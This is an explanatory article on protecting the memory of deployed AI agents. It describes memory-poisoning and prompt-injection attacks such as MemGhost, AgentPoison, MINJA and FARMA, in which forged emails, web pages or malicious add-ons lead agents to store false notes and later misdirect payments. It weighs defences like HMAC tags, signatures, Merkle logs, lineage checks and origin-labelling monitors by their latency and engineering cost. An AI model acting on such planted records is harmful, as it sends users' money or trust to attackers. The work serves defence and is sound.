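# What it costs to protect the memory of deployed AI agents: delay, downtime and engineering work

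## Agent memory and the checks that protect it

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a request, calls tools such as email or a payment system, reads the results and continues. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To give the agent memory, the program saves short pieces of text outside the model and pastes some of them into the model's prompt in later sessions.

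False text in that store can steer the agent long after someone put it there. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Ordinary prompt injection uses planted instructions to trick a model during a single conversation. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

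Operators respond by attaching codes to records and verifying the codes on reading, keeping old versions, and logging changes. Each of these checks takes some time, may keep the agent from using sound memories, and adds another part for someone to maintain.

### What an agent stores, and how a record travels

A memory record is one item that an agent stores. Assistants like Copilot and ChatGPT remember personal preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions such as "always respond formally" (Microsoft, 2026). Agents that do longer jobs also keep summaries, workflow patterns and learned behaviour, according to the Cisco researcher Idan Habler in *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (Help Net Security, 2026). OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its notes in plain text files and loads the core ones at the start of every session. Other agents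 keep records in a database and fetch only the few that seem relevant to the request.

The costs are easier to follow with numbers, so the calculations here use an invented service of the database kind. Small firms use its agent to handle suppliers' invoices, and the agent can read mail, answer suppliers and make payments. A turn is one incoming message and everything the agent does in response. The figures are round and stay the same in every calculation.

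| Quantity | Figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20 a second | 1,728,000 a day |
| Records read | 8 per turn | 160 a second, about 13.8 million a day |
| Records written | 1 a second | 86,400 a day |
| Records stored | 10 million | about 116 days of writing at that rate |
| Model call | 2 seconds | 40 calls running at any moment, if each turn makes one |

Reads outnumber writes by 160 to 1, so a check on every read runs 160 times as often as a check on every write. This matters a lot when the operator decides where to put a resource-intensive check.

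Suppose a customer types, "Harlow Print has changed banks, so pay them at the account ending 4471." The write path is the series of steps that turns this message into a record. The model picks out the fact worth keeping and phrases it as a short note. The program adds an identifier, the writer, the session and the time. It then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and saves the note and embedding in the database.

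Three weeks later an invoice from Harlow Print arrives, and the read path begins. The program computes an embedding for the new request, finds the eight closest records, and pastes them into the prompt. The model reads them along with the invoice and calls the payment tool with the account ending 4471. Unless the program adds labels, the model can judge the records only by their wording.

A record can also change between the two paths. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents index, compress and merge stored records, and notes that a poisoned entry may gain priority and apparent authority when the agent distils it into a general lesson. Records can go wrong without an attacker too. In one benchmark the survey covers, agents sometimes wrote down a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed.

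### Two ways in

An attacker who wants the agent to pay account 9902 can change the store directly if they have write access, whether through a database password, a badly protected file, or a malicious add-on that runs with the agent's permissions. Credentials for the agent platform may be enough, as in a lab test described in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026).

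The other way is to feed the agent content that the agent itself then saves to the store. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) relays an example from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where a paragraph in print too small for people to notice names a company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company.

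Attackers can also plant false memories by email. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes MemGhost, an attack that uses a single message to make a personal agent save a false note, leave it out of its reply, and act on it in a later session. One test case used a false note that the user's daily limit for bank transfers had risen to $10,000. Across 56 test cases, the whole sequence succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 when the agent was working in the background, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Claude Code's development kit on Sonnet 4.6. These runs started with the email already in an inbox that the agent reads, so they don't show how many such messages would get past a spam filter.

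Codes computed on the write path can expose a direct change to memory, because such a change bypasses that path. Content that the agent writes itself gets the same codes as any other record, so the codes don't reveal that it is malicious. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) bases its whole threat model on this second route. Its attacker cannot insert raw entries or read anyone's keys, and can reach memory only through pages, tool results and messages that the agent already accepts. In the hardest case, the attacker scatters harmless-looking pieces over several sources and the agent summarises them, producing an authentic record that carries the payload.

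Three attacks recur in the research literature. AgentPoison (2024) plants records in the memory store that take effect when a request contains a trigger, and it succeeded in at least 80% of trials with fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned. MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), inserts malicious records through ordinary queries alone. MemoryGraft (2025) adds accounts of invented past successes, which the agent later imitates, and needs no trigger. MINJA was tested under idealised conditions, according to a later paper, cited by TechRadar, on health-record agents, so its results (over 95% of injections and over 70% of attacks succeeded) may overstate its effectiveness.

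### How far the attacks have spread

The best evidence from outside research concerns advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies typically put the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available. Microsoft counted attempts, and how often they worked varied between assistants and over time.

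Criminal uses have also turned up, in smaller numbers. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public add-ons ("skills") for OpenClaw, identified 49 as likely malicious, including one that poisons the agent's memory with content the attacker controls. VirusTotal (2026) also lists memory implants among the techniques in its analysis of OpenClaw skills.

Instruction files, which a person normally writes and a coding agent loads and follows, are similar to memory records. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file looked like a dull set of engineering guidelines but was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attempt. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread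 malware in major exploits*, the self-spreading malware of May and June 2026 also exploited coding assistants' configuration files.

The threat is real, but these findings are counts of prompts, add-ons and files. They do not show how often deployed agents end up with poisoned records, let alone how much money is lost per record. An operator deciding whether a check is worthwhile therefore has good numbers for the burden it adds, but not for the loss it prevents.

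### Hash, HMAC tag, digital signature, Merkle log

Four cryptographic tools underlie most of the checks on stored records. The customer's note about Harlow Print can serve as the sample:

> Record 88213. Writer: customer. Session: 112. Time: 3 November 2026, 09:14. Content: "Harlow Print: pay to account ending 4471".

A **hash** function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fixed string of 256 bits. Changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the program stores a record's hash and recomputes it when reading the record, a mismatch shows that the record has changed. But the calculation needs no secret, so someone who can edit both the record and the hash beside it can replace the hash with one that matches the altered record.

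An **HMAC tag** closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the hash. In *SMSR* (2026), a proposed defence for agent memory, a trusted server computes for each record

tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time),

where K is the server's secret key and ‖ means that the program joins the fields end to end. On reading, the program computes the tag again and drops any record whose tag does not match. Under the usual assumptions about HMAC, an attacker without K has at most a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag. The key is symmetric, however: whoever can check a tag can also create one.

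The formula protects only the fields that go into it, so if the service used this version, an attacker could change the writer of record 88213 from "customer" to "supplier email", or the other way round, and the tag would still match. Joining fields carelessly can also give different records the same tag. For example, content ending in 4471 followed by session 112 gives the same run of digits as content ending in 447 followed by session 1112. Ouyang and Hou avoid this problem with a strict format that allows only one encoding of each record.

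A writer makes a **digital signature** with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but that key cannot be used to make one. Ouyang and Hou give the user, the agent and other permitted writers their own keys, so a valid signature also shows whose key signed the record. This begins to establish the record's provenance, or documented origin.

A **Merkle log** protects the list as a whole. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. It keeps a copy of the root somewhere the attacker cannot reach. New entries go on the end, and a change to any old entry would alter the root. To prove that record 88213 is in the log, the program needs only one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree and doesn't have to read the other entries. With one entry for each of the service's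 10 million records, that is at most 24 hashes (2²⁴ is about 16.8 million), or 768 bytes.

The table compares how these tools handle six changes. Its entries apply when the hash is stored in the same database as the record, the tag and signature cover every field, and the attacker cannot add entries to the log.

| What happens | Hash | HMAC tag | Signature | Merkle log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits 4471 to 9902 | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
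| Someone edits the account and replaces the hash | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Someone steals the key used for checking, edits the account and tries to make a new code | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Someone deletes the record | Missed | Missed | Missed | Revealed, if the operator compares store and log |
| Someone puts back an older version with its old code | Missed | Missed | Missed | Revealed, if the program looks for later entries |
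| The agent reads a forged email and writes 9902 itself | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All four checks miss the forged email because nobody tampered with anything. Afterwards, the signature and the log still let an investigator establish which writer saved the false account number and when.

### The three costs

**Latency** is the delay that a check adds to a turn. Describing it takes both a median and a tail latency. The median is the delay that half of all turns stay below. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest turns, such as the slowest 1%. At 20 turns a second, that 1% is 17,280 turns a day.

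A check can delay a small share of turns without changing the median turn time. Suppose the invented service verifies tags through a key service, a separate service that holds the secret keys and checks tags on request. Nearly every verification is too quick to notice, but one in a hundred waits half a second. Each turn needs eight verifications, which run in parallel, and the model call can't start until all eight have finished. If the waits are independent, the share of turns with at least one wait is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The median turn still takes 2 seconds, but about one turn in thirteen takes 2.5 seconds.

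**Availability** covers both the agent and its memory. The agent is available when it answers, and its memory is available when the agent can use the legitimate records it needs. An operator who measures only the answers can miss a memory failure. If a check wrongly rejects one record in 10,000, the service still answers every turn but loses about 1,380 legitimate reads a day to these false rejections. If one of them is the note about Harlow Print, the agent pays the old account or asks the customer again.

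Lin and colleagues propose a test of whether a protected agent can still use its memory. The operator chooses a set of permitted tasks that depend on memory and sets a minimum score in advance, which must be higher than the agent's score with its memory switched off. A protected agent that scores below the minimum fails the test, no matter how secure its records are.

**Complexity** is harder to measure than delay, but an operator can count the components, write paths and states that someone must build and maintain. Ouyang and Hou's design puts six modules around one memory store and gives records four levels of trust. Even plain tagging creates four states that each need a rule. A record's tag may be valid, invalid, missing because the record is older than the scheme, or impossible to check because the key service is down. Write paths are easy to undercount because they include rarely used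 scripts, such as one that someone runs twice a year to import supplier lists. If nobody adapts that script to tag what it writes, every record it imports will fail verification the first time the agent needs it.

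## Choosing a check by the attack it stops

The attacker in the invoice example wants a payment to go to account 9902 instead of 4471. The check that helps depends on how the false number gets into memory, because a stolen database password and a forged email require different defences.

The table adds lineage to the earlier comparison of checks and leaves out the plain hash. Lineage, the chain of sources behind a record, works as a check when the program uses it to decide what the agent may do with that record. The entries assume that the attacker has no keys and can't add to the log, that the codes cover every field, and that the program runs the check on every read.

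| Threat | HMAC tag | Signature | Lineage | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a record | Stops it | Stops it | No help, unless a code also protects the links | Stops it, if each read compares record and log |
| Someone inserts a record without a valid code | Stops it | Stops it | No help on its own | Stops it, if each record needs a log entry |
| The agent itself writes a poisoned record | No help | Shows who wrote it | Can block harmful actions, if the link to the source survives | Shows when it appeared |
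| Someone deletes a record | No help | No help | No help | Shows it, if the operator compares store and log |
| Someone puts back an old version | No help | No help | No help | Shows it, if the program looks for later entries |

Tags and signatures stop the same threats here, so the extra work of signatures is useful only if a checking key leaks or an investigator needs to know who wrote a record.

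### What a tag stops

*SMSR* tests the HMAC tag on its own. An agent answers employees' questions about the policies of an invented company, such as how much they may spend without the finance chief's approval. The agent's memory starts with ten tagged policy notes. In each of 15 scenarios, an attacker adds one to three notes stating a false policy. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also used to judge whether the agent repeats the false policy.

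An attacker who can write to the database but has no key succeeds in 93–100% of scenarios without a defence and in none with the tag. The agent answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the tag.

The other kind of attacker has a legitimate account and gets the false policy into memory by using the agent normally. The server tags these notes like any others, and the attacks still succeed in 93–100% of scenarios.

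Each of these figures comes from a single run of 15 scenarios, so 93% means 14 out of 15, and the small differences between figures are not meaningful. The zero is more reliable than the sample size suggests, because the program drops untagged notes before the model sees them, and any other result would have pointed to a bug. The attackers could only add records, so the test did not cover altered records. Protection against those depends on the mathematics of HMAC and on which fields go into the tag.

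*SMSR* also includes a more realistic attack, in which the attacker only sends queries and the agent writes the false note itself. In all 150 trials, the note reached the pool of records the agent draws on, and the undefended agent gave the false answer in 65.3% of trials. A tag can't lower that figure, so the design adds repeated sampling, which runs the model several times on random subsets of the records.

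The advertising prompts that Microsoft found work the same way, so a tag would accept every note they produce. Suppose 100 people try to plant account 9902 in the invoice service, five with a leaked database password and 95 by email. A perfect tag would stop only the five who use the password.

### Whether a filter can judge the text alone

The operator might try to catch the other 95 with a filter that reads each record and rejects the suspicious ones. *SMSR* claims to prove that no such filter can offer a guarantee, or certificate, meaning a proven upper limit below 100% on the attacker's chance of success. The theorem concerns a deterministic filter f(m, q), which takes a record m and a query q, but no information about who wrote the record, and returns 1 to admit the record or 0 to reject it. According to the theorem, an attacker with unlimited resources can always find a malicious record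 that the filter admits.

The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is a filter that rejects every record, which lets nothing malicious in and leaves the agent as safe as one without a memory. Another is a filter that admits only texts on an approved list, because an attacker can get a record past it only by using a text that someone has already found harmless.

The last step of the proof doesn't follow. The proof plausibly assumes that for any query there is a fluent text with a similar embedding. Adding a false claim to that text produces a malicious record that looks relevant. The proof then concludes that the filter admits this record, but the assumption doesn't imply that a filter admits every record that looks relevant.

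A weaker claim holds without any assumption about embeddings. No filter that uses only the text and the query can admit every true new fact and keep out every false one. For example, the note "Harlow Print: pay to account ending 9902" could come from Harlow Print after a real change of bank, or from a thief. The text and the later query are the same in both cases, so f returns the same value. If that value is 1, the thief's note gets in, and if it is 0, the agent loses the genuine note.

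Both counterexamples avoid this problem by not accepting new facts on their own. A new account number can go on the approved list only after someone has checked it using information from outside the text.

The service needs some information beyond the note's text, and provenance is one source of it. The service could also phone Harlow Print before paying, or look the account up in a trusted register, without knowing who wrote the note. So it doesn't follow either that the program must record provenance when it writes to memory, as *SMSR* concludes.

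*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested the trade-off with a real model as the filter. Three models scored records from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the filter blocked a record. The test included 81 attacks with disguised records and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking score | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions that went through |
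|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

Only the filter setting that blocked everything stopped every attack, but lowering the blocking score from 100 to 75 roughly halved the attacks' success rate without blocking any more legitimate actions. Simpler filters do worse. The filter in *SMSR* combines banned words with two statistical tests, and false policies written in ordinary office prose got past it in all 15 scenarios.

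### Tracing a record back to its sources

MemLineage, a design by Ouyang and Hou, links each new record to the existing records and outside sources that the agent had in its context when it wrote the new one. Ouyang and Hou tested three configurations against three attacks.

| Configuration | Planted record, signed with an unknown key | Planted record, signed with the agent's key | Agent's own summary of planted text |
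|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and a Merkle log | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures, log and lineage | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |

The scripted test harness sends fixed texts through the defences without calling a live model, and a thousand reruns gave identical results. Each cell therefore shows whether the program's rules let the attack through, but does not measure how often the attack would fool a real agent.

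Signatures stopped only one attack, and that result also depends on how the test sets up the attack. Ouyang and Hou model it on AgentPoison and plant the record under a key that the verifier doesn't know. If the same text arrived in an email and the agent saved it, the signature would be valid. Listing the routes into the store is therefore more useful to an operator than counting the named attacks that a defence has stopped.

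Their results with live models point the same way, but the samples are small. In one workflow, the agent summarises an outside document into memory and reads only the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 undefended trials and in none with the lineage check, although with so few trials the true rate with the check could be as high as 16%. In a banking test, the same model was set up to trust whatever its tools returned. It made the attacker's payment in all six cases with no defence, in all six with signatures alone, and in none with the lineage check. However, the planted text in that test came from a tool rather than from memory.

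Weak attacks fail against some models even without a defense. GPT-5.2 never sent the email, with or without one. When Ouyang and Hou ran the three attacks from the table on GPT-5.3-Codex, none succeeded under any configuration. They attribute this to the neutral user request in that run, which did not prompt the model to act on the planted text.

### The lineage rule and its threshold

Every record has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page or a stranger's email). Each link from a parent record p to a new record c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much p influenced c. The operator sets a threshold τ, and the program computes

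trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

A new record gets the worst level among its strongly linked parents. At level 2 or 3, the agent may still read the record and use it in an answer, but a gate in front of the sensitive tools blocks any payment that relies on it.

Suppose the forged email about Harlow Print has level 3 and the threshold is 0.3. The agent saves account 9902 as a note. The link from the email to the note has a weight of 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the note also gets level 3. If the agent later uses the note in a summary of all suppliers, the summary inherits level 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that the warning reaches the end of a chain of any length, provided that every link's weight is above the threshold.

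That condition can fail. In one of their examples, a judge model becomes less certain with each rewriting, so the link at step K has weight 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

| Step K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Above 0.3? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

At the fifth step the record has no strong parent left, so the rule falls back on level 0. A record that descends from a forged email then counts as fully trusted and can justify a payment. These weights come from a script, and nobody has shown that a real judge's scores fall this way, but the example shows that an operator can't choose the threshold by testing a single step. With a higher threshold of 0.5, the warning disappears sooner, at the third step. Of the thresholds that Ouyang and Hou tried with these weights, only 0 and 0.1 kept the warning through all five steps.

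The simplest remedy is to give every record in the prompt a weight of 1, as the scripted test does. The warning then survives at any threshold below 1, but new records also inherit it from sources that had nothing to do with them. The invoice service puts eight records into each prompt, so if 5% of the records it reads are untrusted and they appear independently, 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of new notes become untrusted. Later notes inherit the warning from these, so the share keeps growing, and each untrusted note may later block a legitimate payment.

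Full weights don't help if the program never records the source, because a note without parents also gets level 0. The operator can reverse this default so that a note without parents can't justify a payment, and in the scripted tests this closed the gap. But the customer's genuine message about account 4471 has no parent either, so under the stricter rule the agent would need fresh confirmation before using it.

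### Tying permission to origin

Louck proposes a design that doesn't have to estimate influence. A monitor, a trusted program around the agent, labels each record by the channel it came through: the user, an authenticated tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The monitor ignores any claims in the record about itself, so adding the words "confirmed by the bank" to a forged email doesn't make it more trusted. An untrusted record can't justify a sensitive action, and neither can anything the agent derives from it or the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

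The agent can still pay an account it found in an untrusted email if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the account number. More emails with the same number don't count as confirmation. Alternatively, the user can approve the payment, but the approval works only once, for one payee and one amount.

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. A program explored all 3,270 states the model can reach and found none in which an untrusted record causes a sensitive action without confirmation or approval. When Louck stopped labelling records as they were written, the program found a violation. A further check showed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe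 one, and Louck argued by hand that this holds for any number of records and sessions.

The paper also claims that any gate is unsafe if it decides by content, or by links that an attacker can break. This claim has the same flaw as the theorem in *SMSR*, because a gate that blocks everything is safe.

A bigger limitation is that the proof leaves out the hardest practical step, which is labeling new records correctly. In the model, paraphrasing edits a record in place and cannot change its origin label. A real agent reads several records and writes a new one, and the program has to work out the new record's label from those sources. Louck's monitor gives the new record the worst label among its sources. This is close to lineage with every weight set to 1, and it over-labels in the same way.

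Ouyang and Hou report that lineage stops a poisoned summary, but in one of Louck's tests, on three models, 78% of such attacks got past a lineage check. The results seem to conflict because the two papers treat summaries differently. Louck assumes that summarising breaks the link to the source, while Ouyang and Hou keep the link by counting everything in the prompt as a source. Neither paper measures how often a deployed program loses these links, which an operator would need to know to choose between the designs.

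Origin labels have a clearer advantage when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text. The lineage check in Louck's test allowed the action because it was linked to a trusted tool, and the attack succeeded in 74% of trials, even with a strict rule for missing links. Origin labels stopped the attack because the tool's output inherits the label of its input.

In the main benchmark, run on eight models, none of the four attacks succeeded against the design in 192 trials each. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, and so did 68% of attacks that disguised the record's origin. The design let through every legitimate action that had two confirmations. The benchmark supplies correct labels, so these results mainly confirm the logic of the gate. A test with Mem0, a memory framework that rewrites records as it stores them, comes closer to real use. The attack succeeded in half of 96 undefended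 episodes and in none with the monitor, which keeps its labels outside the store.

The guarantee depends on correct labels, a secure channel for the user's approval and independent confirming sources. Louck tested attacks that controlled some of those sources. The attack always failed with one compromised source but succeeded in 67% of trials with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. Two sources that draw on the same upstream data should count as one, so the operator has to find out where the supplier register gets its account numbers.

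An implementer must also choose between two versions of the payment rule. Louck's description allows a payment only if the account number comes from a trusted source or has the required confirmations, whereas the published algorithm blocks a payment only if the number comes from an untrusted record. If the monitor has lost track of a note's source and labels the note as the agent's own, the algorithm would allow a payment based on it and the description would block that payment. The description is therefore safer to follow.

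Even then, the gate covers only sensitive actions. If a customer asks which account Harlow Print uses, the agent may still answer 9902, and the customer may send money to that account manually.

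## Measuring the delay added by signing and verifying

Signing or verifying a record takes well under a millisecond if the key is on the agent's own machine, and about ten milliseconds if it is in a remote key service. A single delay of either length is small compared with a two-second model call, but the invoice service checks eight records before each call, and some checks get slower as the store grows.

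### Keys on the agent's own machine

Ouyang and Hou timed the steps of MemLineage on a single processor core, one operation at a time. MemLineage signs with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Each time is the median of 200 runs, or 100 for generating log proofs, and is given in microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Path | Operation | Median, µs |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Encode the record as bytes | 8.0 |
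| Write | Sign it | 27.5 |
| Write | Add it to the Merkle log | 3.7 |
| Write | Work out its trust level from eight parents | 1.0 |
| Write | Complete write | 213.6 |
| Read | Verify one signature | 80.8 |
| Read | Generate a log proof, 16 items in the log | 16.4 |
| Read | Generate a log proof, 256 items in the log | 298.7 |
| Read | Check a log proof, 64 items in the log | 3.2 |
| Read | Complete check of one record | 81.9 |
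| Read | Check and label eight records | 717.8 |
| Action | Decide whether to allow a tool call | 0.7 |

The time for computing the trust level covers only the arithmetic. Estimating how much each parent influenced the new record may require a model call, which is far slower.

Signing takes 13% of the 213.6 µs that Ouyang and Hou measured for a write, although they say it accounts for most of the time. Encoding, signing and logging together take 39 µs. They attribute the other 174 µs to work such as creating identifiers, storing the record and encoding it again, which they did not time separately. Their proposal to speed up writes with HMAC tags and fewer signatures could save at most about an eighth of the time, so an operator with slow writes should look at the storage code first. Write time is not a problem for the invoice service, because one write a second uses 0.02% of a core.

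Reads add more total delay than writes because they are far more frequent and verifying a signature takes three times as long as making one. Before each model call, the program checks eight records in about 0.7 ms, spending 90% of that time verifying signatures. This lengthens a two-second turn by 0.04% and, at 20 turns a second, uses 1.4% of one core.

HMAC tags are faster still. In tests described in *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* (2015), making or checking a tag on a client took under 20 µs, while an RSA signature took about 5 ms to make and 0.22 ms to check. But Ed25519 takes less than a millisecond per turn, so speed is a weak reason to choose tags over signatures when the key is local.

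### Proofs from a growing log

MemLineage's design calls for the program to verify both the record's signature and a proof that the record is in the log on every read. The published read time appears to cover only the signature. The reported time for a complete check is 81.9 µs, just 1.1 µs more than for verifying the signature, but checking a log proof takes 3.2 µs and generating one takes at least 16.4 µs. Medians from separate runs don't add up exactly, but the time for eight records also seems too short to include generating the proofs. Subtracting eight signature verifications from that time leaves 71 µs, and generating eight proofs would take 131 µs even with only 16 items in the log.

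The missing step may be the slowest one. With one hash per level of the tree, a proof contains four hashes for 16 items and eight for 256. If the program only had to look these up, the larger log would take twice as long. The measured time rises 18-fold, close to the 16-fold rise in the number of items, so the program probably hashes the entire tree again for every proof. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the extra levels of the tree, but four more levels can't explain a rise that large.

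At 256 items, a proof takes 1.17 µs per item. If the time keeps growing in proportion, the invoice service would see the following:

| Time since launch | Items in the log | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 900 | 1 ms |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 0.1 s |
| 20 days | 1.7 million | 2 s |
| 116 days | 10 million | 12 s |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from a log about 40,000 times smaller. Still, an operator who tested the design with a nearly empty log would notice no delay, but within three weeks a single proof would take as long as the model call. The HMAC tags that Ouyang and Hou suggest for large logs wouldn't help, because they replace only the signatures, and the tree would still have to be hashed.

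The remedy is to store the hashes from every level of the tree. Ten million records need about 20 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 MB. In an append-only log, a completed part of the tree never changes, so each new record adds only its own hash and, on average, one above it. To generate a proof, the program reads up to 24 stored hashes and recomputes the few hashes at the tree's unfinished edge.

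Checking such a proof takes longer than in the table because the tree has 24 levels instead of six. If the time per level is the same, each proof takes about 13 µs to check, or 0.1 ms for eight records. The full read check then takes roughly 0.8 ms per turn, plus the time to fetch the hashes.

The stored hashes don't need special protection as long as the root is safe. If an attacker changes one, the proofs that use it no longer match the root and the program rejects them. The attacker can block legitimate records this way but can't get a false one accepted.

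### Checking what the agent has done

Some false records concern the agent's own work. Suppose the memory store contains the note "Harlow Print's new account was already confirmed by phone." An agent that relies on this note will skip the call and pay. FARMA, an attack published in 2026, plants such notes in an agent's record of its own reasoning. The notes contain no instruction that a filter could recognise.

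Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, propose checking these claims against a separate ledger of safety steps that the agent has carried out. Only the trusted code that performs the actions can write to the ledger. When it has confirmed an account, it adds an event with the action, the subject (here the supplier), the step number and the previous event's tag. It then computes

m_i = HMAC_k(action ‖ subject ‖ step ‖ m_{i−1}),

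where k is a secret key and m_{i−1} is the previous tag. Because each tag depends on the one before, the events form a chain, and changing an old event breaks it.

When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, the program verifies the chain and looks for an event with the same action and subject. Whatever the note's wording, the agent may skip the step only if the chain is intact and the program finds such an event. Otherwise, the program carries out the step.

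Rahman and Kim tested the design on three models in three settings: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. Without a defence, reworded forgeries succeeded in 98% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in 44% on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With the ledger, none succeeded in 300 trials per model. Signed records gave no protection, because the attacker wrote through a hijacked plug-in that was authorised to sign.

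The delay depends on the length of the ledger, because the program verifies the whole chain each time. Rahman and Kim compare this delay with one call to GPT-4o-mini, which took 1,218 ms.

| Events in the ledger | Time per check | Share of the model call |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 ms | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 ms | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 14.6 ms | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 150 ms | 12% |

The paper highlights the 0.12% figure and calls 1,000 events a realistic size. That may be right for a personal assistant, but a busy service will quickly exceed 1,000 events. If one turn in a hundred of the invoice service completes a safety step, the ledger gains 17,280 events a day. A check would take 25 ms after one day. After 116 days it would take about 3 seconds, which is longer than the model call. These times also come from a ledger held in memory, so they leave out the time needed to save events safely and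 coordinate several writers.

Rahman and Kim suggest that the program remember the last tag it verified and check only newer events. They didn't measure this. If the program still searches older events in storage that an attacker can edit, the attacker could insert a false confirmation there, and the program would find it without checking its tag. Recomputing the matching event's tag takes about 1.5 µs and prevents this. The program also needs an index by supplier and action, because otherwise the search gets slower as the ledger grows.

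The false-positive rate was 0% in all nine combinations of model and setting, so the check never refused a skip when the step had really taken place. This follows from the design, because the program leaves the agent's decision alone whenever it finds a matching event, and in these tests the ledger always contained one. A real service's ledger will have gaps, for example when an employee phoned Harlow Print personally or the call took place before the ledger existed. The program would then repeat a step that someone had already completed.

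A ledger can also let the agent skip checks it should make. Events in the ledger don't expire, so last year's confirmation of Harlow Print would still let the agent skip the phone call after the supplier changed banks. Using both the supplier and the account number as the event's subject would prevent this.

### Moving the key to a key service

A local key sits in the memory of the agent's server. An intruder who copies it can sign false records elsewhere until the operator replaces it. A key service does not release the key, so an intruder can only request codes, and only while they have access to the service. But every check then requires a network call.

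AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this arrangement for agent memory, but its guidance is inconsistent about how often to check. In *Secure agent memory and state*, HMAC verification "runs on every memory read" at the fourth of five maturity levels. The more detailed instructions in *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* call for a tag on sensitive records when a workload needs more than the memory product's built-in audit trail. The same page lists skipping integrity checks on reads as a common mistake.

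The invoice service makes 160 calls a second if it checks every read. If one of the eight records in each prompt contains payment details and the program checks only that one, the number falls to 20.

If the program verifies only records labeled sensitive, an attacker with write access can insert a note about account 9902 and label it an ordinary preference, and the program will never check its tag. A safer rule is to verify every record the agent relies on for a payment, whatever its label. But the program can identify those records only after the model has proposed the payment, so unverified text will already have influenced the model.

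The best measurements of call times come from Webb, Niure Kandel and colleagues (2026), in *Microbenchmarking Cloud Cryptographic Workloads for Privacy-Preserving Healthcare IoT*. They ran small programs on AWS Lambda, which runs code on request, and had each one call AWS's key service, KMS, with a 4-kilobyte message. The times are means for programs that were already running.

| Operation | Fastest set-up | Cheapest set-up |
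|---|---|---|
| Make an HMAC tag (SHA-256) | 8.1 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Make an elliptic-curve signature (P-256) | 8.0 ms | 12.6 ms |
| Verify an elliptic-curve signature (P-256) | 8.5 ms | 13.5 ms |

These times cover the whole run of the program, so the call itself takes somewhat less. Tags and signatures take almost the same time, although a local tag is much faster than a local signature. The network and the service's handling evidently account for nearly all of the delay, so switching from signatures to tags saves almost no time here.

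Calls to KMS can also take much longer. In the AWS forum thread *kms signing performance with asymmetric ecc nist p256 key is slow*, a user reported a total time of about 250 ms with KMS and 25 ms after moving to local keys. This is one person's report and it doesn't describe the network, but it is a reason to measure the delay from the machine that will run the agent.

At an assumed 10 ms per call, the invoice service faces these delays:

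| Where the program checks eight records | Added to each turn | Share of a 2-second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Locally, with signatures | 0.7 ms | 0.04% |
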